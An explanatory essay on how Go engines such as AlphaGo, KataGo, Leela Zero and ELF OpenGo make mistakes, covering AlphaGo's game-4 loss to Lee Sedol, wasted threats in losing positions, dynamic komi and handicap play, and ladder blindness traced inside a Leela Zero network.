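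In Coconote's transcript, a team member explains that he "had a poke around in AlphaGo" and found this probability for move 37. Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, also attributes the figure to AlphaGo's calculations. For move 78, the film shows the team looking up the number after the game, and somebody reads out 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000. Uberdude recalled an interview in which Hassabis put it at less than 1 in 10,000. So one in 10,000 is a rounded figure, at least for Lee's move.

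Both numbers are almost certainly priors from the policy network, so they estimate how often strong amateurs would choose the move. One of the team goes further in the film and says that only one human in 10,000 would have found the wedge. The prior can't show that, because a professional who spends a long time on a position and rejects everything else, as Lee did, chooses a move quite differently from an amateur in an online game.

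AlphaGo gave its own move 37 a prior as tiny as the one it gave Lee's move 78, but still played it, because a low prior makes the search consider a move later but does not exclude it. The low prior for move 78 is therefore not enough to explain the loss.

If the wedge fails against L10, AlphaGo's search was not clearly wrong to give it few visits during Lee's turn. AlphaGo's error was to miss that refutation after Lee had played the wedge.

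### The proposed causes

Uberdude suggested how the low prior could still have contributed. After each move by the opponent, AlphaGo keeps the part of its search tree that follows from that move and continues from there, so it has already done much of the work for an expected move. For a move with a prior of 0.007%, a search of a million passes would have left only about 70 passes, spread over dozens of possible replies. AlphaGo's answer to the wedge would then have depended almost entirely on the search it ran afterwards, which Uberdude thought would be much weaker reading than usual.

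In the same discussion as Solomon, a player called yoyoma replied with a chart of the time each side had used. AlphaGo took its usual minute or so over move 79. It took longer over move 87, which would fit a program that spends more time when its evaluation changes suddenly, but apparently not when its opponent plays an unexpected move. Yoyoma doubted that more time at move 79 would have helped, since the winrate did not fall until eight moves later.

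That seems only partly right, perhaps only about the timing, because a longer search can find a better reply without the winrate falling.

The eight-move delay is better evidence about the moves after 79. AlphaGo ran new searches at moves 81, 83 and 85, with the wedge already on the board, and Hassabis's account implies that they didn't reveal the danger either. A shortage of reusable search at move 79 can't explain those later failures.

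Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, discussed the mistake in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. Wineandgolover's forum thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* includes yoyoma's notes on the talk. Huang's slide listed two possible explanations, both phrased as questions. One was a horizon effect, in which the decisive consequence lies deeper than the search reaches. The other was that the value network was weak because it had seen too few similar positions in training.

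Before DeepMind published any analysis, David Ormerod of the website Go Game Guru blamed only the search. He wrote that the loss probably came from a known weakness of MCTS, which prunes lines that seem unimportant and can prune an important one by mistake. AlphaGo's search doesn't delete such lines, but a line that gets ten visits out of 100,000 is effectively ignored.

This makes "too deep" a slightly misleading description. In Coconote's transcript, someone on the team asks whether the search had gone 95 moves ahead when it made the mistake. If it had, AlphaGo could follow its preferred line far beyond move 87. An MCTS program searches some lines deeper than others, and it can miss a refutation only eight moves long if the moves are improbable enough.

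Robert Jasiek, another player in the discussion, thought the team relied too much on neural networks. He argued that AlphaGo lost because it had not read, which he defined as working through every serious reply. Uberdude objected that humans don't read either by this definition. Jasiek was right about what was missing at move 79, but a program that checks every serious reply must first decide which replies are serious, and AlphaGo used its policy network for that.

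The other explanation on Huang's slide, the lack of similar positions, is closely connected to the low prior. A move to which the policy network assigns a very low probability is rare in the search, and its consequences are also rare in the self-play games used to train the value network. According to yoyoma's notes, there were 30 million of these games. If a position of this kind arose in one game in a thousand, and the program then played the wedge one time in 10,000, the training games would contain about three examples.

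Gowan, a player in the thread started by apetresc, objected that a wedge is a basic type of tesuji that AlphaGo should have seen. Another player replied that the wedge was much less ordinary with a black stone already at M11, and that its purpose depended on a separate fight outside. A network can evaluate a local pattern well in general and still misjudge it in a rare combination like this one.

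DeepMind knew about such weaknesses before the match. In the film, Fan Hui, whom the company had hired as an adviser, says he found a big one while playing against the program. A team member describes "tricky lumps of knowledge" that AlphaGo understood very poorly, where it might evaluate a dead group as alive. The team called these errors delusions and tried to correct them, but ran out of time. After game 4, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said that because the program learned from self-play, "it's hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur". According to beSUCCESS, he also said that weaknesses were hard to find through internal evaluations alone, which was one reason for playing Lee.

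### More training with the same objective

Huang told his audience that the latest version now answered move 78 correctly. As far as yoyoma could tell, the team had mostly just trained the program more. The mistake disappeared while the objective stayed the same, which suggests that the cause was a capability gap. More training can improve both the priors and the value network, so the fix doesn't show which of Huang's explanations was right.

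Leela Zero provides a partial check because it had the same win-or-loss objective but trained on no human games. In early 2018 a user tried the position on one of its smaller networks. Before the wedge, the engine gave Black more than an 80% chance of winning, and it did not consider the wedge for White even after about five million passes. After the wedge, it repeated AlphaGo's replies at moves 79 and 81, even with a million passes, and first chose a different move at 83. So the blind spot did not depend on imitating amateurs, and a fairly large search did not remove it.

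The user then let Leela Zero play both sides from move 83, and Black won. This result complicates the usual account that K10 lost the game. K10 may have been an inferior reply that still left Black ahead, with the decisive mistake at move 83 or later. The evidence is weak, though, because the same network played both sides, so White could have missed winning moves that Black failed to prevent.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review of the game with the engine KataGo, found that KataGo would keep a comfortable lead as Black after move 78. This agrees with Redmond's finding that the wedge did not work. The review is only weak evidence about AlphaGo's objective, because KataGo is a stronger engine and its training also takes the score into account.

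The perfect-player test leads to the same conclusion as Huang's fix, if the professionals and KataGo are right that Black was winning after move 78. In that case, AlphaGo turned a won position into a lost one, which a perfect player with the same objective would never do, whether the decisive mistake was K10 or a later move. There is also no obvious way the objective could have favoured K10. At a winrate of 70%, AlphaGo still had much to gain from a better move, and the collapse of Black's centre reduced both its score and its chance of winning.

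Silver later described a broader version of the same fix in Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers*. He said that the team had collected 100 positions in which AlphaGo had delusions, and that AlphaZero evaluated all of them correctly by the end of its training. Asked whether this had required specific additional training, he credited ordinary reinforcement learning, which lets a program find and correct the holes in its knowledge. When the team restarted the training from new random weights, the delusions disappeared again, in roughly the same order.

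The repeated runs are good evidence that the improvement was not just luck with one network. Somebody in Huang's audience had asked how many more holes like the one in game 4 AlphaGo's network contained. The runs can't be used to estimate that number, since the team could only test positions it had already recognised as delusions. Attackers trained specifically to look for blind spots later found serious ones in KataGo.

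## Odd moves from a losing position

AlphaGo's winrate fell sharply at move 87 of the fourth game, but the program resigned only after Lee's move 180. Some of its moves in between looked absurd to strong players. Anders Kierulf, who wrote the Go program SmartGo, described a fall from "godlike play to kyu-level petulance" in *Wishful Thinking* (2016), a post from the day of the game. Kyu ranks are below dan ranks.

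### Threats that don't work

Kierulf gives moves 87 and 161 as examples, describing both as threats that the opponent can easily refute and that lose points or at least reduce later opportunities. Move 87, which extends the four cut-off stones, is useful only if White fails to respond properly.

Under the Chinese rules of the match, a failed threat doesn't necessarily lose points. If Black puts a doomed stone inside White's area and White answers there too, each side has used one move and the final count stays the same. Black usually loses options instead. White's answer may repair a weakness that Black could have exploited later, and Black can't use the same threat again if a ko starts. Good players who are behind therefore save their threats until they need them.

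According to Kierulf, AlphaGo's search was good enough to find the correct answer to such a threat. But the search also tried White moves elsewhere, which let the threat succeed. It averaged all these results, so a threat that should never work added a little to the winrate.

Suppose a quiet move gives AlphaGo a winrate of 20%. A threat gives it 19% if White answers correctly and 90% if White plays elsewhere. If White plays elsewhere in 2% of the search simulations that follow the threat, the average is 0.98 × 19% + 0.02 × 90% = 20.4%, and the threat looks better than the quiet move. The two moves look equal when White plays elsewhere in about 1.4% of those simulations.

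More search weakens this effect. Suppose White's correct answer has a prior of 0.9, a single move elsewhere has a prior of 0.1, and the search chooses moves by AlphaGo's formula with c = 5. In the first 100 passes through the threat, the search tries the move elsewhere twice, matching the 2% in the example. In the first 10,000, it tries that move only about 33 times, because the results are so bad for White. The threat's average is then 19.2%, and the quiet move is correctly ahead.

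After 10,000 passes the false bonus is therefore only about 0.2 percentage points, so it can change the engine's choice only if the threat barely lowers the winrate. The size of that drop depends on how far behind the engine is. In the logistic model from the discussion of slack moves, losing a point lowers the winrate by roughly β × winrate × (1 − winrate). If β is 0.1, the drop is 1.6 percentage points at a winrate of 20%, but only 0.2 at a winrate of 2%. A threat that loses a point is therefore clearly bad at 20% and about break-even at 2%.

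Rollouts could prolong the bias, because they supplied half of each leaf's value and their crude policy sometimes left a threat unanswered however long the search ran. Kierulf thought that the value network would rate the exchange as bad for Black, but that AlphaGo had no way to give it more weight than the rollouts in such a case.

He proposed that the search stop averaging over the replies to a threat. He argued that whether the opponent answers is a yes-or-no decision, so the search should use minimax, which values a move by the opponent's best reply alone. This would remove the false bonus. But the search averages partly because its individual estimates are noisy, and the reply that looks best for White may only look best by chance. The program would also have to recognise which moves are threats.

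### Pushing the loss out of view

Aja Huang's talk listed a horizon effect as a possible cause of the mistake at move 79. The same effect is a well-known source of pointless threats. A simple program might search exactly eight moves ahead and find that it will lose a group on the seventh. If it first makes a threat that the opponent must answer, the group dies on the ninth move instead, which the search doesn't reach. The program then scores the position as if the threat had saved the group. On its next turn the search finds the loss again, so the program makes another threat, and this can continue until it runs out of threats.

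AlphaGo's search has no fixed depth, but it can make a similar error because it has to find a refutation separately after each move it considers. Suppose it has spent 5,000 search passes on a quiet move and found White's refutation, which lowered the winrate to 30%. A threat with only 500 passes may still show the value network's original estimate of 60%. The refutation works equally well after the threat and White's answer, but the search hasn't found it there yet. The search then shifts its passes to the threat, and if time runs out before it finds the refutation again, AlphaGo may play the threat.

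The horizon effect fits move 87 better than move 161. AlphaGo's winrate was falling at move 87, so its search was probably still uncovering the loss when it chose the move. By move 161 the centre had been broken for more than 70 moves, and the value network should have rated the position as bad without any search. The horizon effect could explain the later move only if AlphaGo faced a further loss that its search had not yet found. Kierulf's explanation doesn't depend on a hidden loss, so it could apply to both moves.

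### What a losing engine should play

If AlphaGo's position was truly lost, every legal move was worth the same, so a perfect player with the same objective could have played moves 87 and 161. But strong players had good reason to call these moves bad. A player who is behind can still win if the opponent makes a mistake, and should choose moves that make one likely. An obvious threat is a poor choice because almost any competent player will answer it correctly.

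AlphaGo's training rewarded looking for chances of this kind to some extent, because its winrate estimates came from games between fallible players. A move that sets a difficult problem should therefore have a higher winrate than one that sets an easy problem, even if both are theoretically lost. By this standard, wasting a threat is a mistake whenever the engine still has a real chance of winning that the waste could reduce.

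The resignation rule suggests that AlphaGo still had such a chance, at least by its own estimate. If the version that played Lee used the published 10% threshold, its estimated winrate was still at least 10% at move 161. At that level, points and options noticeably affect the winrate, so indifference can't explain a threat that gave them away. It would be a capability gap if AlphaGo estimated that the exchange would lose almost nothing and a small bias in the search was enough to select it, or if it misjudged how much the exchange would lose, and one of these must have happened.

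Engines that don't resign can reach positions where their winrate is practically zero. They are then nearly indifferent between moves, as they are when they play many of their slack moves in won games. *One last rumination on dynamic komi*, a mailing-list post about Monte Carlo programs, observes that their play in such positions resembles random play, whereas humans try to catch up. A win-or-loss reward gives an engine no reason to catch up unless its search finds at least a few lines in which it wins.

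A subtler problem is that self-play teaches an engine what will trouble a copy of itself, while the best practical move depends on the actual opponent, who may have quite different weaknesses. The game designer Frank Lantz compares this to poker in an interview with the American Go teacher Nate Morse. A poker player who plays perfectly can't be exploited, but wins less than they could against a drunk tourist. Lantz suggests in *go lives* that something similar is true of Go, although Go has no hidden cards.

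### Handicap games and dynamic komi

An engine that gives a handicap is losing before it plays its first stone. Baudiš (2011) reports that Monte Carlo tree search often plays unreasonably in such games, and attributes this to a low signal-to-noise ratio. The same problem occurs when the engine receives the handicap, so against a strong human its extra stones are "in some sense a disadvantage".

Smith (2019), in *Human vs AI handicap go*, estimates that if an engine wins only 2% of its playouts, only about 2% of them are informative, whereas in an even position all of them are. Smith proposes giving the engine a false komi, a bonus of points that exists only inside the search, to bring its apparent winrate back to about 50%. Go programmers call this dynamic komi, and the program changes it as the game proceeds.

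For example, an engine that is 18 points behind might have a winrate of 2%. In the logistic model, a move that gains two points raises this to about 3%, a difference easy to miss among noisy playouts. If the program adds a virtual bonus of 17 points, it counts any playout it loses by less than 17 as a win, and the same two-point gain raises the apparent winrate from 45% to 55%. Playout results vary more at 50% than at 2%, but the difference between the moves is ten times as large, so the engine needs only about a tenth as many playouts to detect it. The advantage is smaller than Smith's figures suggest, but still considerable.

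The bonus eventually has to shrink, or the engine will count a 16-point loss in the real game as a win. A program can reduce the bonus on a fixed schedule that reaches zero before the endgame. It can also adjust the bonus to keep the apparent winrate within a chosen range. As the opponent makes mistakes, the apparent winrate rises and the program lowers the bonus until, ideally, it is winning the real game. A human operator can also adjust the bonus by hand, which Althöfer discussed in a follow-up to Baudiš's article.

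Baudiš, who co-wrote the open-source program Pachi, compared several methods of setting the bonus and measured how dynamic komi affected the playing strength of a leading Monte Carlo program. He also compared playout-based tree search with traditional tree search in extreme positions. From the results, he conjectured about how well a search tree tolerates changes to its evaluation during a search. This matters for dynamic komi because changing the bonus mid-search leaves the tree full of results scored under the old one.

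*One last rumination on dynamic komi* acknowledges the main objection, which is that the engine no longer maximises its chance of winning the actual game. Suppose that one move loses by 10 points for certain, while another loses by 40 points nine times in ten and wins the tenth time. With a virtual bonus of 17 points, the engine chooses the first move, because a 10-point loss counts as a win. Without the bonus, it would correctly choose the second, the only one that can win. Dynamic komi makes a losing engine play sensible, patient Go, which works against an opponent who steadily gives away points. Against an opponent who rarely does, the engine needs to take risks that the bonus discourages.

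Pachi also used a gentler correction that reserved a small part of each playout's value for the score. A loss by half a point counted as about 0.04, a loss by 40 points or more counted as 0, and any win counted as at least 0.96. When no line wins, the engine therefore favors lines that lose by less. The correction barely affects the choice between a likely win and a likely loss, so it interferes with the objective of winning much less than a 17-point bonus does.

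Kierulf found that dynamic komi helped SmartGo play more reasonable moves in handicap games, but he did not expect it to work for AlphaGo. AlphaGo could have rescored its rollouts with any komi, but its value network had learned only from games with a komi of 7.5.

David Wu tried a different approach with KataGo, which he described in *KataGo new run* under the username lightvector. In a small share of the training games, a version with many playouts faced a version with few. The stronger side started at a disadvantage, with its opponent receiving either handicap stones or a large komi. An extra input to the network identified the stronger side. The network learned that the stronger side did well by making the game messy and the weaker side by keeping it simple.

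In a real handicap game, KataGo searches as usual but gives its network an input marking White as the stronger player. The weaker side is still supposed to play its best, and Wu did not expect more mistakes in the variations, but each side now looks for positions that would favour it if a strong player and a weak one played the rest of the game. One early result was that KataGo no longer opened handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 points, as it and similar bots used to. Wu guessed that those invasions settled the corners too quickly and made the game too easy for a weaker opponent.

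Wu's training is closer to what a human expert does, because it gives the engine a reason to expect mistakes from its opponent instead of lowering the target, as dynamic komi does. The remaining weakness is that the imagined opponent is a version of KataGo with less search, which may not make the same mistakes as a human.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match in Seoul against KataGo, which gave him two handicap stones. Shin had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

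White received only half a point of komi, so the two stones gave Shin a lead of about 18.5 points. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts his winrate at the start of the third game at 99%. KataGo began at about 1%, far below the level at which AlphaGo would have resigned. Two stones were not usually enough for professionals to beat a strong engine. Morse estimates that FineArt, another strong engine, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals with this handicap, though those games are faster.

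KataGo won the first game on 17 July. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, reported that Shin resigned after 245 moves. The strangest move of the match was KataGo's first stone in this game, a high approach to a corner from three spaces away, which Morse counts as move 3.

KataGo played the move with the handicap mode that came out of Wu's training turned off. Morse had thought the mode must be on because the move was so unusual, and he calls the move extremely unlikely without it. The small amount of randomness in KataGo's search could in theory have produced the move, but Morse finds that hard to believe too.

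Whatever its cause, the move did not hurt KataGo, and unlike AlphaGo's threats, it gave the opponent a problem that he handled badly. Shin took it as a sign that the engine was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best ones, and he began too defensively. He then felt he had to make up for that, started a fight in the centre and lost.

Shin won the second game on 19 July by 4.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) gives its length as 290 moves, but the Yangcheng Evening News gives 299. Shin chose the flying knife, a long and complicated corner sequence that fills a large part of the board. He had memorised the correct moves, many of them from KataGo itself. The sequence left the engine less room to catch up, and Shin kept most of his lead.

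Morse's explanation is that KataGo cannot represent an opponent who has studied. The engine evaluated the corner as a difficult fight in which Black could easily go wrong, but Shin was mostly recalling known moves. This is the mismatch between the training opponent and the real one, and the handicap mode might not have corrected it, because a weaker copy of KataGo also has to work out the flying knife during the game.

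KataGo counterattacked in the middle game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. Morse noticed some unusual moves by KataGo during this fight. He hesitates to call them mistakes, but thinks they may have slightly reduced its chances, which were poor throughout. People who ran KataGo at home with much longer searches got different moves. This suggests that the short thinking time weakened KataGo's play, though different moves are not always better.

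The third game, on 21 July, was much quieter. *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (천, 2026) reported that Shin won by 11.5 points in 221 moves. According to Guancha, there was no fierce fighting. Shin attacked at move 80, built a large area from the top into the centre and turned it into territory. He had planned to avoid fights and protect his lead.

KataGo recovered only about 7 of its 18.5 points. Morse found nothing in Shin's play that he would call an error, only a gradual loss of points, much of it deliberate. KataGo needed complications to catch up, and Shin was giving up small amounts to simplify the position. AlphaGo had made similar trades when it was ahead.

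Morse thinks KataGo was not aggressive enough for a handicap game. Without the handicap mode, it chose moves as if two equal players would finish the game. Such an engine has little reason to try a risky move that an equal opponent would refute, even if its actual opponent might miss the refutation. Its moves can all be good against an equal opponent and still give it almost no chance of recovering 18 points.

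So KataGo's play in the two lost games was mostly insufficient rather than odd. Morse mentions nothing like AlphaGo's move 161, even though KataGo started from a much lower winrate. One likely reason is that KataGo's training also gives weight to the score, so it still favors moves that improve the score when it is almost certain to lose. But KataGo is also much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, which could also explain the difference, and three games are too few to tell which explanation is right.

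It is also uncertain why KataGo lost. The missing handicap mode is part of the objective because it determines which opponent the engine plans for, while the 20-second limit and the ban on thinking during Shin's turns restricted what the engine could calculate. Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes Shin as wanting to try again under less favourable conditions, and Morse expects that the sponsors may allow both the handicap mode and thinking on the opponent's time next year. If they change both at once and KataGo wins, the result won't show which change mattered. A better test would be to run KataGo from the same positions in games 2 and 3, with the handicap mode on but the time limit unchanged.

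## Ladder blindness in Leela Zero and other open engines

It is hard to prove that any particular move in a game like Shin Jin-seo's against KataGo was a mistake, because nobody can compute the best moves. Mistakes in ladders are much easier to prove, because a simple program can work out whether a ladder captures its target. ELF OpenGo misjudged ladders even when it was beating top professionals, and Leela Zero had similar trouble for much of its training.

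### How a ladder works

The ladder below comes from xela's *How LZ reads out ladders*, a forum thread that tests several Leela Zero networks. X is Black and O is White. The numbers give the order of play, and White plays the odd-numbered moves.

```
     C D E F G H J K
 8   . . . . . . . .
 7   . . . . 7 . . .
 6   . . . 3 6 8 . .
 5   X O O 2 4 5 . .
 4   X X O X 1 . . .
 3   . O X O . . . .
 2   . X X O . . . .
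```

The black stone at F4 starts with two liberties, G4 and F5. White plays move 1 at G4, which puts the stone in atari. Black extends to F5, and the string now has liberties at F6 and G5. White fills F6, Black extends to G5, White fills H5, and so on. Each white move reduces Black to one liberty, and Black's reply brings the number back to two. Every four moves, the pattern shifts one point up and one point to the right.

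If nothing is in the way, the chase continues to the far side of the board, where Black has no room to gain a second liberty and White captures the whole string. If a black stone, called a ladder breaker, lies on the path, the string connects to it and has too many liberties for White to continue. White's chasing stones are then scattered along both sides of the black string, with many points where Black can attack two of them at once.

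In xela's second test position, Black has a stone at Q16, in the opposite corner, which the running string would reach on move 42. This one stone, twelve rows away, makes move 1 a mistake when it would otherwise be the best move on the board.

A defender who runs from a working ladder adds stones to a string that will die, and an attacker who starts a broken ladder ruins his own position. Good players therefore work out the result in advance and rarely play a ladder to the end.

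Humans can read a long ladder because each side has only one sensible move at each step, which leaves a single line to follow. John Fairbairn, a player, says in MikeKyle's *Deep learning and ladder blindness* that people seldom do even this much, and instead use a "rule of six", checking whose stones lie in a strip six points wide along the ladder's path. Not every player uses the rule, since Uberdude, a 4-dan amateur, had never heard of it.

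### Why ladders are hard for a network and a search

Leela Zero's network consists mostly of convolutional layers. Each one combines the numbers at every point on the board with those at its eight neighbours, so information can travel only one point per layer. A five-block network has 11 of these layers, two per block plus one at the start, so they can't connect the stone at Q16 with White's decision at G4, twelve rows away. Only the simple final layers, which combine the whole board, could connect them.

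A ten-block network has 21 convolutional layers, enough to connect any two points on the board, but it still has to learn which information to pass on. In MikeKyle's thread, a player called moha describes one rule that would work: find the nearest stone along the ladder's diagonal, check its colour, and compare its distance with that of the nearest enemy stone on the neighbouring diagonal. The network would need several layers together to carry these intermediate results across the board. Moha thought this was close to the limit of what ordinary training could discover.

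*ELF OpenGo* suggests that its network hadn't found such a rule. It says that convolutional networks may memorise specific situations because they lack the right inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn some kinds of pattern more easily than others. In a post on the same research, Facebook AI Research (2019) wrote that each extra length of ladder probably required extra training.

Search may not make up for what the network doesn't know about ladders. Facebook AI Research points out that few visits reach the end of a long ladder, even if each correct move is very probable. If each forced move gets 80% of the visits that reached the previous one, and alternatives get the rest, about two of 1,600 visits are left after 30 moves (1,600 × 0.8³⁰). The search would need nearly 12,000 visits for an average of one to reach move 42, where the black string reaches Q16.

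A real search can do better than this because it stops visiting the alternatives once they turn out badly. In xela's tests, where the ladder began on the next move, some small Leela Zero networks followed a working ladder to its end in fewer than 100 visits. If a ladder begins several moves into a variation, the search may not give that variation enough visits to determine whether the ladder works.

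MCTS also has to find a refutation separately in each variation, as it does after a threat, so a search that considers dozens of variations may have to solve the same ladder dozens of times. A person reads a ladder once and checks it again only when a new stone might change it.

### Why self-play is slow to correct the error

In Uberdude's *Leela Zero Stuck*, a forum thread from January 2018, Bill Spight suggested that self-play had not fixed Leela Zero's trouble with ladders because both sides have the same weaknesses. If White starts a broken ladder and Black also misreads it as working, Black will abandon the stone. White then gains from the mistake, so the training data make it look like a good move.

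Self-play does sometimes punish a bad ladder. Yuandong Tian, lead author of the ELF OpenGo paper, describes the process in his slides, *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*. The engine runs from a working ladder and loses, later runs a shorter distance and loses again, and eventually doesn't run at all. It learns this slowly because only one long path is correct. The learning also depends on an opponent who plays the whole chase accurately, so an engine that can't yet play ladders gets few clear examples to learn from.

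A network that cannot yet tell working ladders from failing ones may learn to treat them all alike. In Uberdude's thread, kwhyte predicted that a network would first learn to treat unclear ladders as working, because running from a ladder that works is a much worse mistake than chasing in one that fails. Leela Zero did this for a time. According to a comment by Uberdude in xela's thread, ELF OpenGo tended to treat ladders as failing, and so went wrong when they worked.

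These opposite habits are good evidence that the reward did not cause the errors. Both engines learned from wins and losses alone, and neither gained anything by misjudging a ladder. A perfect player with that reward would play a ladder whenever it helped to win, and only then.

The reward could still affect how an engine uses ladders it can't judge. MikeKyle suggested that such an engine would treat an unread ladder as a coin toss, avoiding it when ahead and seeking it when behind. This would be sensible for a player who only wants to win, if the ladder really were a coin toss. Moha replied that it is unwise to assume the opponent has the same blindness. In self-play, though, the opponent always has it, so the gamble looks better in training than it would against a human.

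Moha also thought that the test for promoting new Leela Zero networks encouraged such gambles. The project stopped a test match early if the first results favoured one side strongly enough. Games decided by an early ladder finished sooner, so quick wins counted for more than slow ones. If he was right, this small specification effect came from the promotion test, not from the reward for winning.

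### ELF OpenGo's ladder test

According to dfan, another player in MikeKyle's thread, two of the inputs to the 2016 AlphaGo's network checked for ladders. moha calls them "ladder capture" and "ladder escape". DeepMind removed these inputs from AlphaGo Zero to show that a program could reach the top level without hand-crafted help. The new network received only the stones, their recent history and the player to move, so it had to learn ladders for itself. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood them only "much later in training".

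Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also left out the ladder inputs, which dfan believed was partly because their developers wanted to confirm that DeepMind's results could be reproduced. He expected that adding the inputs would make both engines stronger.

The ELF OpenGo team measured the problem during their main training run. They had put an early version of the engine on an online server where Go programs play each other, and collected 100 games there that contained ladders. From each game they took the position in which the ladder was decided, then rotated and reflected these positions to get 800. The team then tested networks from different stages of training on them, at 1,600 and 6,400 visits per move.

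The mistake rate fluctuated considerably during training. It generally fell while the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, stayed constant. When the team cut the learning rate, ladder play got worse before recovering. Using 6,400 visits generally helped, but the engine still made mistakes late in training. In the 80% example, quadrupling the visits extends the search by only about six moves, so a modest improvement is roughly what one would expect.

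The team describe their positions as difficult, so the mistake rate doesn't measure how often the engine went wrong in ordinary games. ELF OpenGo's winrate did drop suddenly during some of its games against professionals, which the team attribute to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals were never able to keep the advantage.

In the slides, Tian answers "No" to the question of whether the team had solved ladders, and explains that the engine stayed strong by playing other moves to avoid them. Avoiding ladders limits the damage, but the engine must play worse when a ladder is the best move available.

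Later training helped in at least one case. In *Elf OpenGo paper released*, a forum thread from 2019, Uberdude tested a position from a professional game in which the ladder worked, so the defender should not run. The first public ELF network favored running. The second favored it briefly during the search, but no longer did after a few thousand visits. He warned that a search of about 1,600 visits might stop while the network still favored running.

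### Leela Zero from 5 to 40 blocks

Leela Zero's volunteers moved to larger networks as training went on, and the project kept the old ones, so users could compare them. xela tested seven networks, at 2,000 visits each, on the same corner position with two different surroundings. White's ladder at G4 works in the first, where any other move is a mistake, but G4 is a mistake in the second because the black stone at Q16 breaks the ladder.

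| Network | Blocks | Prior for G4, ladder works | Prior for G4, ladder broken | Visits to G4, ladder broken | Plays the broken ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | No |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | No |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | No |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | Yes |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | Yes |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | Yes |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | No |

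The first six networks gave G4 almost the same prior whether or not the ladder worked. They had learned that this kind of atari is usually good, but the stone in the far corner had practically no effect on the prior. Only the 40-block network distinguished the two positions without searching.

The small networks still avoided the broken ladder, but for different reasons. Network 45 avoided it by accident, since it chose C3 in both positions and so missed the working ladder too. It was already strong enough to challenge dan-level amateurs, but when it searched the ladder it often gave atari from the wrong side. Even with a million visits in the first position, where the ladder worked, it still chose C3, which received 967,909 visits to the ladder's 13,831. Network 57 searched the broken ladder far enough to reject it, which took a little over 500 visits.

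The networks of 10, 15 and 20 blocks were much stronger overall but did worse on the broken ladder. Network 116 rated Black as more likely to ignore the atari and play in another corner than to escape. It gave the escape a prior of 6%, and the search gave it just 34 visits. Those visits followed the ladder for 21 moves, halfway to Q16. At that point the network still gave White a 79% chance of winning, so the search went no deeper.

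In this case, better priors made the engine's search more efficient but also led it to discard the line that refuted its move. A weakness can therefore grow for a while as an engine improves. Someone who tested only networks 57 and 173 might conclude that training made ladder mistakes more common and wrongly blame the win-probability objective.

The value network's estimates could be just as slow to reflect a ladder's outcome. In the working ladder, network 91's search went almost to the end and reached a position where White was one move from finishing the chase. The value network still gave Black a 69% chance of winning. After White's move, the estimate for White became 100%.

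After the 40-block network succeeded, xela wondered whether its larger size had solved the problem. The network had also trained on more games, so size may not have been the only reason. Uberdude suggested that it might only have learned to associate a black stone in the top right with a broken ladder. He proposed moving the stone one point at a time to see whether the evaluation changed exactly when the ladder started to work.

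Dave Sigaty, the 6-dan amateur who had earlier defended AlphaGo's cautious endgame play, soon found a failure in a later network, number 266. He let White start the working ladder, then had Black play a ladder breaker at P15. White needed to deal with the stone in the lower left before it escaped, but the engine favored a reply near P15. Of its 1.3 million visits to the position after that reply, only three explored Black's escape. When Sigaty played the escape himself, White's winrate fell within 2,000 visits.

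Like the shorter searches, the long one failed because the move that mattered had a low prior. Low priors may also have caused AlphaGo to miss some of Lee Sedol's replies in game 4. According to xela, a blind spot in the policy takes "a massive number of playouts" to fix.

### Inside the network

Researchers have since traced how the 40-block network distinguishes working ladders from broken ones. They made 50 pairs of boards, with each pair identical except that one board had a ladder breaker, and varied the positions of the ladder and the breaker. Without search, the network typically gave the chasing move a prior of 39.7% when the ladder worked and 3.4% when it was broken. Uberdude had suspected that the network might have just memorised one arrangement of stones, but these results show it hadn't.

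Each block of the network produces 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. To find which channels carried information about the breaker, the researchers ran the network on a board without a breaker, but replaced one channel's numbers with those from the matching board with a breaker. If the prior fell, that channel carried this information.

Replacing a single channel in the first five blocks produced about 80% of the full effect on a logarithmic scale, enough to lower the prior from 39.7% to about 6%. This changed only 1,805 numbers, five grids of 361, in a network that produces 10,240 such grids. The next most important channel produced about 16% of the effect.

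The network also computes this result very early. Each block has two convolutional layers, so it can move information by at most two points. In one of the examples, information about the breaker needed at least four blocks to reach the ladder, and the channel already differed sharply between the two boards by the fifth block. The remaining 35 or so blocks mostly use this result.

This channel seems to register whether something lies further along the diagonal, but it doesn't recognise ladders. When the researchers moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's priors changed completely while the channel stayed nearly the same, so other parts of the network must detect the ladder. The channel's signal is close to the intermediate result moha had described. It is less clear how the network computes this signal. The researchers found 154 contributing channels in the first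 four blocks, but these accounted for only about 40% of the main channel's effect.

Ladders running in the other three directions appear to have similar channels. A convolutional network doesn't automatically treat rotated boards as equivalent, so it has to learn each direction separately. The network was also much worse at judging ladders that had already run longer or shorter distances than the two used in the experiment. The researchers suspected that long ladders were rare in its training because strong players don't play them out. What the network learned works at many places on the board but not at every ladder length, so the ELF OpenGo team's explanation, memorised situations, seems partly right for Leela Zero too.

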